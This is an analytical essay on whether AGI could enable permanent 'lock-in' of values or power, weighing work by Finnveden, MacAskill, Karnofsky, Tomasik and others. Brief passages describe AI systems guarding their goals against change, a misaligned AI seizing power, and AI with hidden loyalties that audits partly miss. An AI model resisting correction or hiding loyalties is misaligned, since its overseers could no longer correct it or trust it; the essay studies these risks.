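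Finnveden and colleagues conclude that watching each person constantly would use only a small share of what the economy could produce, because they expect AGI to make society much richer and computing much cheaper. That seems plausible a few decades after AGI, but much less so in the first few years if chips remained expensive. A new regime would then have to choose whom to watch, and it would be most exposed to revolt just after taking power.

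### What the institution would really need to control

Full surveillance is the most a dominant institution would need. Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably manage with much less, though they call this part of their argument more speculative. The institution could give some essential work to systems that were not perfectly loyal, supervising them lightly or using several independent suppliers so that no single failure would matter.

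The institution would have to stop others from acquiring enough weapons to defeat it or defend themselves against it. With a very large military lead, it would probably notice a rival army without watching everyone. Weapons that could destroy the whole world at once might require closer surveillance. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to deal with such weapons, so this burden isn't specific to lock-in.

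It would also have to stop groups from escaping into space, where they could build their own civilisation and return as a serious enemy. The danger would pass once the institution had sent out its own colonists and held everything within reach. Until then, it would have to control every space launch, which is easier than controlling what people say to each other.

Human dictatorships also censor ideas, largely because the people who keep them in power might come to believe those ideas. Loyal AI systems would make most censorship unnecessary. The paper allows for two exceptions. The institution might have to stop people from inventing or spreading any arguments that could change its AI systems' goals. If it used a stable but less capable kind of AI, it might also have to stop anyone from developing a more capable one. Both exceptions become more likely if the institution has trouble keeping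 its systems' goals from drifting, so it would need to control its subjects more tightly if it could not fully trust those systems.

Among threats that could destroy the institution, the authors are most uncertain about cyberattacks. They think some hacks might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised but not if it were decentralised. Copies on different continents would not help if they all ran the same software and an attacker found a flaw in it. The institution could use several different designs, but then it would have to verify the loyalty of each one separately.

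### Rivals on Earth and beyond it

Past regimes often fell to foreign armies, but a dominant institution would face none. A weak faction might still invent something that gave it a decisive advantage. Finnveden and colleagues think this is implausible if one side already dominates and has unlimited loyal workers, because the invention would have to favour the faction's values strongly enough to overcome that lead.

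This reply is convincing for a power that is already far ahead, but it doesn't cover two blocs of similar strength, each with its own loyal AI, where a single breakthrough could decide the contest. The authors say they assumed something close to a single world power to show that stability is feasible in at least that case. In 2025, Forethought took up the separate question of whether one power would become dominant.

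Alien civilisations are the clearest exception, because they might be stronger than the institution when the two first met. If defenders in space had such an advantage that nobody could take occupied territory, the institution could keep its values within its own borders. If invasion were possible, the outcome would be very hard to predict.

The paper cites models in which humanity's descendants would probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that make aliens common. Aliens therefore matter little to whether an institution could last millions of years, but a great deal to whether it could last trillions. About 150 billion years from now, space will have expanded so far that travellers could reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled all of those by then would never meet an outsider again.

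### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues state their confidence in each part of the argument separately.

| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| AGI would make it possible to store complex values without loss | "Seems solid" |
| A dominant institution could protect itself from disruption | "Seems solid" |
| Its AI systems could be aligned and kept from drifting | "Somewhat less certain" |
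| A civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth | "Especially confident" |
| A society could stay stable for a trillion years, apart from alien contact | More likely than not, and worth at least 20 percent |

The argument can be no more certain than its weakest necessary step. A reader who gave 95 percent to storage, 95 percent to protection from disruption and 60 percent to alignment and stable goals, and treated these as independent, would get about 54 percent overall. Raising the first two to 100 percent would add only about six points.

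The authors can be especially confident that such an institution could last millions of years, because a civilisation could survive that long in complete stagnation. To last a trillion years, a civilisation would at least have to learn to leave Earth before it stagnated. It would also have to survive physical events that nobody can foresee, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years.

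In the trillion-year row, "more likely than not" is the authors' own view and implies a credence above 50 percent. They think the arguments support the lower figure of 20 percent "fairly robustly", so that even a reader who is less convinced than they are should give the possibility at least that much weight.

Both figures are about whether such a society is possible, not whether anyone will build one. For example, if there is a 60 percent chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, and a 5 percent chance that a sufficiently powerful group would build one if it could, the probability that people build one is 3 percent.

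## Would anyone choose to build one?

Storage, loyal AI systems and overwhelming force would let a powerful group make an institution last, but would not make the group want to. Finnveden and colleagues discuss that motivation in one short section and give no estimate of how likely it is. The 5 percent figure for willingness in the last example was invented, and how far to adjust it depends on who would want a permanent institution and why.

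### Motives for permanence

A dictator is the obvious candidate, since some authoritarian leaders do seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, but the name suggests he might have tried to lock in his regime if he had had better technology.

Most of the other motives that Finnveden and colleagues list are more respectable. Anyone with a preference about the future has some reason to stop events from straying too far from it. A libertarian group, for example, might set up very long-lasting constraints against interference with individual freedom. Other people might want to prevent something from ever happening, such as the use of a weapon that could bring down civilisation, and a ban that lapsed after 200 years would not be enough. People who feared that fanatics would one day lock in their values might also build something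 permanent to stop them.

People might want stability even if they had no interest in the distant future. AGI could think much faster than humans and so speed up inventions, shifts of power and wars. If history ran fifty times faster, a person would live through fifty years of upheaval every year. Leaders who wanted to keep their positions, or just to stay alive, would have to make the world far more stable than it would be by default. They might set up central enforcement of international agreements and continuous vetting of essential AI systems. After that, extending stability from a lifetime to many thousands of years might take little extra effort, though Finnveden and colleagues admit that each extension might instead take more effort than the last. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill adds that rulers who expected to live indefinitely could want such lasting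 stability out of self-interest alone, without any ideology.

Karnofsky suggests how an elected government might come to want lock-in. Officials today see their job as improving people's lives, which gives them a reason to allow change. If science neared its limits and little remained to improve, some governments might prefer to keep things as they were.

AI systems could have such a motive too. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered the agent to enjoy burning them, it would destroy what it now values, so it has a strong reason to protect its goals from change. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that served a government and to a misaligned one that had seized power.

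Not all of these motives lead to global value lock-in.

| Motive | What people would want to fix | Would it fix the values of the powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler's ambition | Who rules, and perhaps an ideology | Yes, if the ruler's own values are settled |
| Protecting a principle | One right or rule | Only in part |
| Preventing a catastrophe | A ban on certain weapons | Hardly at all |
| Surviving fast change | Who holds power, for a lifetime | Not at first |
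| An AI system protecting its goals | Everything the system cares about | Yes, if the system holds power |

The motives that most people share support narrow lock-ins, such as a permanent ban on one kind of weapon, which would still let the world adopt almost any moral code. A forecast of a broad lock-in has to rely on less common motives, or on a narrow lock-in that grows. MacAskill thinks a narrow lock-in could grow, since the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that then led to a much more thorough lock-in.

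### What purges are evidence for

MacAskill's evidence that powerful people would try to control the future consists mostly of historical purges. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. MacAskill adds that leaders in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus have more recently entrenched or extended their power.

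These cases suggest that at least some rulers with loyal AI would crush their rivals. They don't show how many would, because MacAskill chose them as examples of purges and doesn't count the rulers who tolerated their opponents or gave up power. They are also weak evidence that rulers want permanence. A queen who outlaws the other side's worship can still change her mind, but the founder of the strictest kind of lock-in could not. Caplan's history of totalitarian states, by contrast, describes how the successors of Stalin and Mao inherited a working system of terror and chose to relax it.

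But MacAskill argues that anyone likely to become a global dictator is more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If so, the fact that most people would refuse to build a permanent regime is weak evidence of what a hegemon would do, though it is stronger evidence if an elected government or a broad coalition gains that power first.

MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on the historical cases. Once people have secured their power for a short time, he asks, "why should they not do so for a little bit longer?" Power helps its holders protect whatever they value, and others will take it if they can. Giving it up may even look reckless, because a liberal government that left the future open would risk an eventual fascist takeover, and a fascist government would have the same worry about communism or liberal democracy.

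The same reasoning applies to every prime minister who has lost an election, yet most of them leave. They leave partly because soldiers, judges and officials would refuse to help them stay, making it dangerous or impossible, and partly because they believe they should. Loyal AI systems could remove the first reason but not the second. How persuasive MacAskill's question is therefore depends on how much of today's restraint comes from other people's power to resist, which neither he nor Finnveden and colleagues try to measure.

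### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Lock-in could happen without anyone setting out to rule for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They spend that decade making it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, and spend those 20 years securing another 40. He calls the point at which this process can sustain itself "lock-in escape velocity".

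Finnveden and colleagues had described the same gradual process in 2022 and explained why it makes lock-in easier to start. The founders wouldn't have to accept all the drawbacks at once, and they could begin without having all the technology or knowing what they wanted to preserve. A group reluctant to commit itself could first make society stable in other ways, reflect for hundreds of years, and slowly become so confident in its values that it would almost certainly never depart from them. There might be no identifiable moment when lock-in occurred.

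Whether the process works depends on the risk at each stage. If the first stage lasts 10 years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, the first 17 stages cover about 1.3 million years. Calculations using made-up risk figures give results that vary a great deal.

| Chance of losing power during a stage | Chance of surviving all 17 stages |
|---|---|
| 10% in every stage | 17% |
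| 5% in every stage | 42% |
| 10% in the first stage, then half as much each time | 81% |

Even the top row assumes steady improvement, since a constant risk per stage means the yearly risk halves each time the stages double in length. To make long survival likely, the leaders would have to cut the yearly risk to about a quarter of its previous level at each stage.

Several things could stop them. A foreign rival could interrupt the sequence, although MacAskill's example avoids this by starting with a world government. The leaders, who agreed at first only because they had put off deciding what to preserve, could later quarrel over it. After finding a technique that secured the regime for 20 years, they might not find one that secured it for 40. The regime would also face its greatest danger in the first stage, before it had enough chips to watch everyone.

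The leaders could also change their minds. Being free to stop after ten years makes the first step more tempting, but it also lets them or their successors stop before any later step. Gradual entrenchment is therefore a good answer to the objection that lock-in would cost too much or need technology that doesn't exist, but a weaker answer to the objection that people wouldn't want it.

MacAskill thinks lock-in may already have begun without anyone intending it. The founders of the United States helped liberal values last, in modified form, for over 250 years by writing them into the Constitution. If the country wins a race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on those ideals, its founders will have steered the long-term future. He offers this only as a possibility, and it depends on choices other people have yet to make. It therefore shows how an early decision might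 matter for a very long time, rather than how one group could extend its own rule step by step.

### A small chance every year

Finnveden and colleagues give a more abstract reason to expect lock-in. If there is some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, then over a long enough period civilisation will almost certainly enter one. With a yearly chance *p*, the probability of having done so within *t* years is

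1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

| Yearly chance | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Every row approaches 100 percent in the long run, whatever the yearly chance, but over one century the yearly chance makes a large difference. Someone who finds the argument completely convincing could believe in a 1 percent chance of lock-in by 2100 or a 63 percent chance, because the argument supports only the claim that lock-in happens eventually.

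MacAskill's two credences in *What We Owe the Future* fit this pattern, but he did not say that he reasoned this way. A constant chance of 10 percent per century would reach 80 percent after about 1,500 years.

The conclusion also fails if the yearly chance of entering a stable state falls quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century because people get better at preventing tyranny. The probability of ever entering such a state is then only about 18 percent, however long civilisation lasts.

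Finnveden and colleagues reply that many stable states seem possible now, so if all of them became permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised. That is right, but it establishes only a minimal kind of lock-in. For example, a world that could never become a dictatorship would have one fixed feature, but everything else about it might keep changing.

A stable state must also be one that civilisation can't leave. Tomasik compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling at random for long enough may drop into the hole and stay there, but he adds that it may never fall in, or that something may easily knock it out. Suppose civilisation has a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a stable state and, once in one, a 0.01 percent chance each year of leaving. It would spend about 91 percent of its time in stable states, each lasting 10,000 years on average.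 But it would pass through about ninety of them in a million years, so none would decide the long-run future.

Extinction is the only state that civilisation surely can't leave, and it would prevent lock-in if it came first. If each had a constant 0.1 percent chance per year, extinction would come first in half of all futures.

Karnofsky gives a reason why a society might have fewer chances to leave lock-in than to enter it. Over time, an "anti-lock-in" society keeps getting new opportunities to become a "pro-lock-in" one, whereas a few years as a "pro-lock-in" society could be enough to make lock-in last indefinitely. This asymmetry holds if only one side uses the new technology. But a society that wanted to stay open could use the same loyal AI systems to block any attempt at lock-in, which would make it hard to change too.

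He also explains how "eventually" could become "this century". Digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, might live much faster than humans. If they ran a thousand times faster, ten calendar years would contain 10,000 years of their experience, and a yearly chance of 0.1 percent would become near-certainty within a decade. This argument works only if the chance depends on how much thinking and politics takes place. If it depends on building weapons, moving armies or settling new territory, it would rise much less, because faster minds would not speed those up as much. Karnofsky does not estimate how much of the chance depends on each.

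Even if lock-in were certain, it might not preserve anything that people value today. Tomasik thinks that values may drift so far before they settle that present-day humans would find them almost completely alien. He argues that it would be very surprising if, of all the forms of life over billions of years, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values survived. This is a reason to start with a low credence in lock-in soon, but not a decisive one, because some generation would have to be the first to build AGI, and evidence that AGI is close would be evidence that this generation is unusual.

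### Karnofsky's weak point

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of *The Most Important Century*, his blog series on Cold Takes. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in*, published the following year, supplied much of the missing detail about feasibility.

Karnofsky could make this concession because his main conclusion does not depend on lock-in. If advanced AI led to a world run by digital people or misaligned AI, this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape that transition, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. He was more worried about another weak point in his argument, whether advanced AI would change the world very quickly or very much at all. MacAskill's argument depends more on lock-in, because his case for improving the future's trajectory requires effects that last.

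Robin Hanson had criticised the series on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and he and Karnofsky briefly discussed it in the comments. According to Karnofsky, Hanson argued that a government with total control at home could still face attack from abroad. Better technology would not obviously change that, so military competition might keep the world in constant flux.

Karnofsky replies that competition might end in several ways. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The major powers might foresee this and negotiate a division of the galaxy. Or space settlements might prove much easier to defend than to attack. He claims only that each of these is possible. The first requires the kind of sudden AI takeoff that Hanson doubts, the second requires a treaty that someone can enforce, and nobody yet knows whether defenders in space would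 have the advantage.

He also points out that Hanson's alternative is fairly predictable, because the population would grow until everyone had to work almost constantly to survive, and beings suited to that life would take over. If Hanson is right about competition, founders' willingness to build a permanent institution matters much less to the long-run outcome than MacAskill thinks.

Karnofsky was less guarded on the Dwarkesh Podcast than in his essay. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him for the odds of lock-in given transformative AI, he said that it was very hard to put a probability on it, then suggested "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that". He was describing how seriously he takes the idea that an explosion of progress could hit a wall and leave very stable societies. It isn't clear whether he meant the chance that such stability would be possible or that it would happen. On the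 second reading, someone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance this century would put the chance of it leading to lock-in at roughly 12 to 25 percent, with some of that perhaps coming after 2100.

### Could influence freeze without a founder?

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) describes how lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. Wealthy people today can't reliably pass on their influence, because they need other people to work for them and those people have their own values. AI systems could take on their owners' values and build more systems with the same values. An owner who began with 10 percent of the world's resources and reinvested them might then keep that share as the world economy grew.

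Tomasik doubts that the shares would stay fixed. Some investors will back the next Google and others the next Pets.com, a failed online retailer. Wars don't destroy wealth at random either, and Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from its government's values. Other powers may form a coalition against anyone who looks likely to dominate. Christiano accepted that shares might vary a lot and claimed only that they would be constant on average. Tomasik quotes him as saying that he didn't think the argument was too likely to be true.

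An average share is still a kind of influence, even though the owner of 10 percent might end up with nothing or with half the world. Because of that uncertainty, the outcome would not be locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. But it could count as persistent path-dependence, MacAskill's looser idea, because the distribution of wealth when AGI arrived would predictably change what to expect from the future, and this would require no motives beyond ordinary greed and patience.

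### Reasons to refuse

Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement would be a much larger obstacle than cost for people who want lock-in. They expect AGI to make society extremely rich, which would make stability easier to afford. If output per person rose a hundredfold and a government spent half of it on stability, people would still be fifty times richer than before. Groups that want to use as much of space as possible and value the distant future as highly as the present would have even more reason to pay.

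Disagreement is harder to overcome, because rival powers would have to agree on what to preserve and trust each other to keep the bargain. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AI could help, because rivals could design systems to pursue a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes a treaty under which two countries check that all of each other's police and military AI systems follow its terms. Both proposals rely on inspecting an AI system's goals far more reliably than the auditors in *AuditBench* could. Disagreement also protects against lock-in only while several powers remain, since a hegemon would not need to bargain.

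Some people, including MacAskill, would refuse because they want to keep their options open. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage from his book in which he says that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better.

However, one government's refusal doesn't bind the next. If twenty successive world governments each had a 10 percent chance of choosing lock-in, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would choose it. A government that wanted its refusal to last would need to protect it with something durable, such as the kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues suggest, which nobody can overthrow but which can still change through voting or moral reflection.

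Such an institution would need much of the same machinery as a dictatorship, including AI systems that nobody could turn against it. It would differ in whom those systems obeyed, and the people who controlled them might later decide to end the debate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition than under competition itself.

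## How did Forethought reach its figure of one third in 2025?

In the introduction to "Persistent Path-Dependence", MacAskill (2025) estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Forethought published the essay on 3 August 2025 as the fourth in the series *Better Futures*. He goes on to argue that lasting effects are reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes, but he doesn't show how that argument produces a figure of one third.

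### Is extinction a special case?

MacAskill wrote the essay to answer people who think that only extinction would have lasting effects. He argues that human extinction would mostly change who occupies our part of the universe. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle the region.

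If each chance is 50 percent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). This fits his example in which preventing extinction is worth 75 percent less than it first appears, assuming the replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average.

MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. As in *What We Owe the Future*, he counts a society run by AI as a civilisation, so anyone who calls takeover a long-term disaster is judging that one civilisation would be worse than another. He sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover for long-term reasons, but a more thorough sceptic can doubt both comparisons.

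### Seven ways for an effect to last

MacAskill describes seven developments that could make an effect last. Some would give people more control over the future, and others would remove things that have disrupted such control in the past.

| Development | How it could make an effect last |
|---|---|
| AGI-enforced constitutions and treaties | An AGI interprets and enforces the founders' rules indefinitely |
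| Immortality | The same people or digital minds stay in power |
| Designed successors | People choose the values of the beings that come after them |
| Self-modification | People fix their own beliefs or preferences |
| Technological maturity | No new invention arrives to upset the existing order |
| Concentrated power | No rival remains to force a change |
| Defence-dominance | Rivals remain, but none can take another's territory |

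The idea of an AGI-enforced constitution comes from Finnveden and colleagues. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He adds that a single country could set up such a system within its own borders, and that the system could last indefinitely if the country later became the world's hegemon or kept its share of global power.

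To illustrate immortality, he imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That would solve the succession problem Caplan described and leave no posts from which a reformer could rise.

MacAskill says that most new beings after AGI will probably be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could therefore create a population that sincerely supported the regime and didn't need to be watched. This would eventually avoid the enormous cost of giving everyone a watcher, but not at first, because people born before the regime would still have their own views.

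Designing successors could also freeze values in a democracy, without anyone seizing power. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better theories replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that trained every new mind to accept its current morality would lose one of its main sources of progress.

With self-modification, a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and social pressure might push ordinary people to do something similar with views their community approved of. Some preferences would be hard to reverse because they include a wish to keep them. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, would be unlikely to undo the choice.

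Technological maturity would end the disruption caused by new inventions, and better forecasting would help leaders avoid losing power by mistake. Defence-dominance could stop conquest even in a world with many powers. MacAskill gives the example of nuclear weapons, which make attacking a weaker country too dangerous even though they destroy rather than protect. But he says in a footnote that defence-dominance would not itself amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread without anyone gaining territory.

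A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. The reader suspected that they would compete until natural selection decided the outcome, leaving the future no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. Other readers argued that people who locked in their beliefs would lose to people who kept the ability to change.

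The essay partly answers this, since rivals could not eliminate one another if one power had already won or if defenders had a strong advantage. But this makes the developments depend on each other. Immortality, designed successors and self-modification would let people keep their values, but those people would also need protection from competitors. Treating the seven developments as separate chances of lock-in and adding them up would therefore be a mistake.

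### How soon could it happen?

MacAskill next argues that these developments could arrive soon. He begins with the forecasting website Metaculus, where the forecast in 2025 was a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. He calls this a rough indicator and notes that it uses only one definition of AGI. On these odds, AGI would probably arrive early enough to leave decades of the century for people to build AGI-enforced institutions.

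He then says advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological progress and industrial growth. This premise draws on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper in which MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce something like a century's worth of progress in a decade once it can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect very rapid progress even if AI does not improve itself in a feedback loop, computing power stops growing in the near term, and algorithms improve more slowly.

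Rapid progress matters to the argument because it would bring the seven developments close together. At ten times the normal speed, technologies that would have taken 200 years to arrive would take 20. A society would have much less time to adapt to immortality, for example, before it also had to decide how to design new minds.

In his summary, MacAskill also puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. This is the probability of an event, while the one third in his headline estimate is a share of variance.

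#### How a small lead could become hegemony

Even if no small group seized power, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others. He reasons that capability would grow faster than exponentially, so a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage.

Suppose one country is a month ahead of another. If both double their AI capability every year, the leader stays about 6 percent ahead. Suppose instead that growth accelerates, and that after *t* months the leader's capability is proportional to 1/(24 − *t*) and the follower's to 1/(25 − *t*).

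| Months since the start | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, steady doubling | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 times | 1.04 times |
| 12 | 1.06 times | 1.08 times |
| 23 | 1.06 times | 2 times |
| 23.9 | 1.06 times | 11 times |

The lead is still one month, but a month now adds much more capability. The formula eventually gives infinite capability, so real growth would have to slow before then. If the leader reached a limit at 23.9 months, the follower would reach the same limit at 24.9 months, and the two would be equal again. The leader would have had at least twice the follower's capability for less than two months. To become a lasting hegemon, it would have to use that time to disarm its rival or stop it from catching up.

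In a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss one possible route to hegemony. They consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude rivals but not use it. If he is right, hegemony is less likely than the size of the lead suggests, because it also requires a government willing to use force against a nuclear power.

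In the same newsletter, James Tillman suggests another source of advantage. He argues that some AI models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. He thinks this probably speeds up the most impressive advances and changes the race between developers. It might favour whoever has the most chips, even over a rival with an equally good model, though he treats this kind of improvement as recent and not yet fully mastered.

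Hegemony for a country would not by itself put a small group in charge. MacAskill cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, as a reason to expect more coups, but does not take a probability from it. In his summary, AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties that nobody could detect, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI with the skills needed for a coup, such as cyberwarfare and weapons development. The audits in *AuditBench* give some support to the worry about secret loyalties, since even the best tool missed about four in ten planted behaviours.

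#### Longer lives and distant stars

An intelligence explosion would also strengthen the motives for entrenchment described earlier, such as the wish of rulers with indefinite lifespans to stay in power. Leaders would want surveillance to protect them from new bioweapons and persuasive new ideologies, and it would also help them keep power. If they extended their rule in stages, it could last forever only if its yearly risk of falling shrank faster than 1/*t*.

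The last step concerns space settlement, which MacAskill thinks could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Small spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light could reach every star system in the Milky Way, and other galaxies too, using minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. But one minute of the Sun's output is nearly 40 million years of humanity's present energy use, so only a civilisation that had already built a vast industry in space could easily supply it.

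He thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, and the defender would probably see them coming. The defender could keep its resources moving at random, so the attacker would know only where they had been years earlier. The defender could also surround the system with dust, which would be extremely destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light. It could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

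If MacAskill is right, the first distribution of star systems would strongly influence every later one. Under a rule of finders keepers, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade or give away some of their systems, but they would start from the original distribution.

In the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should work on space governance when a dominant power could ignore treaties and later governments could override them. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but said the case for the work did not mainly depend on them. He thinks expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries. His answer implies that a legal division of the stars would last if each owner could defend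 its share, not just because governments had signed it, so this part of the argument depends heavily on defence-dominance.

### Which steps have numbers?

Few of the steps have a probability attached to them.

| Step | How likely MacAskill says it is |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2045 | 77%, from Metaculus |
| AGI by 2100 | 90%, from Metaculus |
| Advanced AI leads to explosive technological and industrial growth | "More likely than not" |
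| An intelligence explosion concentrates power | "Fairly likely" |
| A global hegemon arises in the decades after AGI | "Reasonably likely" |
| A hegemon takes lock-in measures to protect its position | "Likely" |
| Star systems are defence-dominant | "More likely than not" |
| Extensive control over the future becomes possible this century | "Fairly likely" |
| Someone tries to exert that control, once it is possible | "Fairly likely" |
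| Events in our lifetime have persistent path-dependent effects | "Reasonably likely" |

The numbers at the top are other people's forecasts. The probability for the explosive-growth step is implicitly at least 50 percent, and multiplying it by the 90 percent for AGI gives roughly 45 percent or more for explosive growth this century. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gave faster-than-exponential growth a 30 percent chance. The two events differ, but he seems to have become more confident about fast growth between 2022 and 2025.

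The two "fairly likely" steps near the bottom aren't enough to reconstruct MacAskill's estimate, because he doesn't say how often attempts at control succeed or how much of the future's value a successful attempt would settle. The steps give only the chance that control becomes possible and someone tries to exert it. If each meant 60 percent, that chance would be 36 percent, which is close to a third, but probably by coincidence. If each meant 80 percent, it would be 64 percent.

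### What a third of the variance means

Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the future is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the mean is 50, both outcomes are 50 away from it, and the variance is 50² = 2,500.

By 2100, events may have settled some of that uncertainty. The variance would be zero if they had settled everything and still 2,500 if they had settled nothing. MacAskill expects it to be about two thirds of its present level on average, or about 1,667 in this example.

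Statisticians write the relationship as

Var(*V*) = E[Var(*V* | *X*)] + Var(E[*V* | *X*])

where *V* is the value of the future and *X* is everything that has happened by 2100. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that we should expect to remain, and the second is the part that events explain. MacAskill's claim is that the second term is about a third of the total.

Two very different worlds fit this claim. In one, there is a one-in-three chance that a dictator will take over the world this century and settle the future completely, fixing its value at 0 or 100 with equal chances. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected variance in 2100 is

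(1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 2,500) ≈ 1,667

In the other world, nobody locks in anything completely, but one of two rival blocs is certain to become dominant this century. If bloc A wins, the chance of the good future rises from 50 to 79 percent. If bloc B wins, it falls to 21 percent. Each bloc has an even chance of winning. Whichever wins, the remaining variance is

0.79 × 0.21 × 100² ≈ 1,660

which is again about two thirds of 2,500. The correlation between the winner and the value of the future is about 0.58. A correlation of 0 would mean that the winner told us nothing about the future's value, and 1 would mean that it told us everything. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance explained, and 0.58² is about a third.

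Many combinations between these two worlds give the same result.

| Chance of the event this century | Share of the variance it settles if it happens | Correlation with the future's value if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | All of it | 1.00 |
| 1 in 2 | Two thirds | 0.82 |
| 2 in 3 | Half | 0.71 |
| Certain | One third | 0.58 |

The figure of one third is therefore not the probability of lock-in. If lock-in means entering a state that civilisation will almost never leave, its probability is one in three in the dictator's world and could be zero in the world of the two blocs. The probability of persistent path-dependence in the world of the blocs is 100 percent, because which bloc wins is certain to matter. Since the figure is not a probability of lock-in, it is impossible to tell whether MacAskill has raised or lowered his 2022 credence of more than 10 percent for value lock-in this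 century.

The figure also depends on what counts as settling something. Scientists might discover that travel between stars is impossible. That would make the future's value easier to predict, even though no decision had changed it. Or a war might decide who ruled forever without making the future's value easier to predict, if nobody could tell which side would rule better. MacAskill presumably means the effect of events, because he offers the figure as a more precise version of his claim about events. He doesn't say whether he left discoveries out.

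### Why most of the fall lies outside extinction and AI takeover

In the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives two more numbers that let readers check the second half of his claim. He imagines someone who thinks that humanity has more than an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will on average be worth less than 10 percent of the best feasible one. He says this is close to his own view. By survival he means avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI.

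This example assumes an exactly 80 percent chance of survival, with surviving futures worth 10 out of 100 on average and the others worth nothing. By 2100 people will know whether humanity has survived. The share of the total variance that this knowledge removes depends on how much the surviving futures differ in value.

| Value of the surviving futures | Share of the total variance that survival explains |
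|---|---|
| All worth exactly 10 | 100% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 20 | About 38% |
| One in ten worth 100, the rest worth nothing | About 2% |

In the middle row, survival alone would account for more than a third of the variance, and MacAskill would be wrong that most of the fall comes from other things. In the bottom row, survival accounts for almost none of the variance, so nearly all of the fall would have to come from events that affect how good a surviving civilisation becomes. His claim therefore requires surviving futures to vary greatly in value.

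MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the series that the best futures are a narrow target and that futures run by different groups of humans probably differ dramatically in value, even when they are equally easy to imagine. A reader who expects most surviving civilisations to turn out about equally well should reject the claim about extinction and takeover, even if they accept the whole argument about timing.

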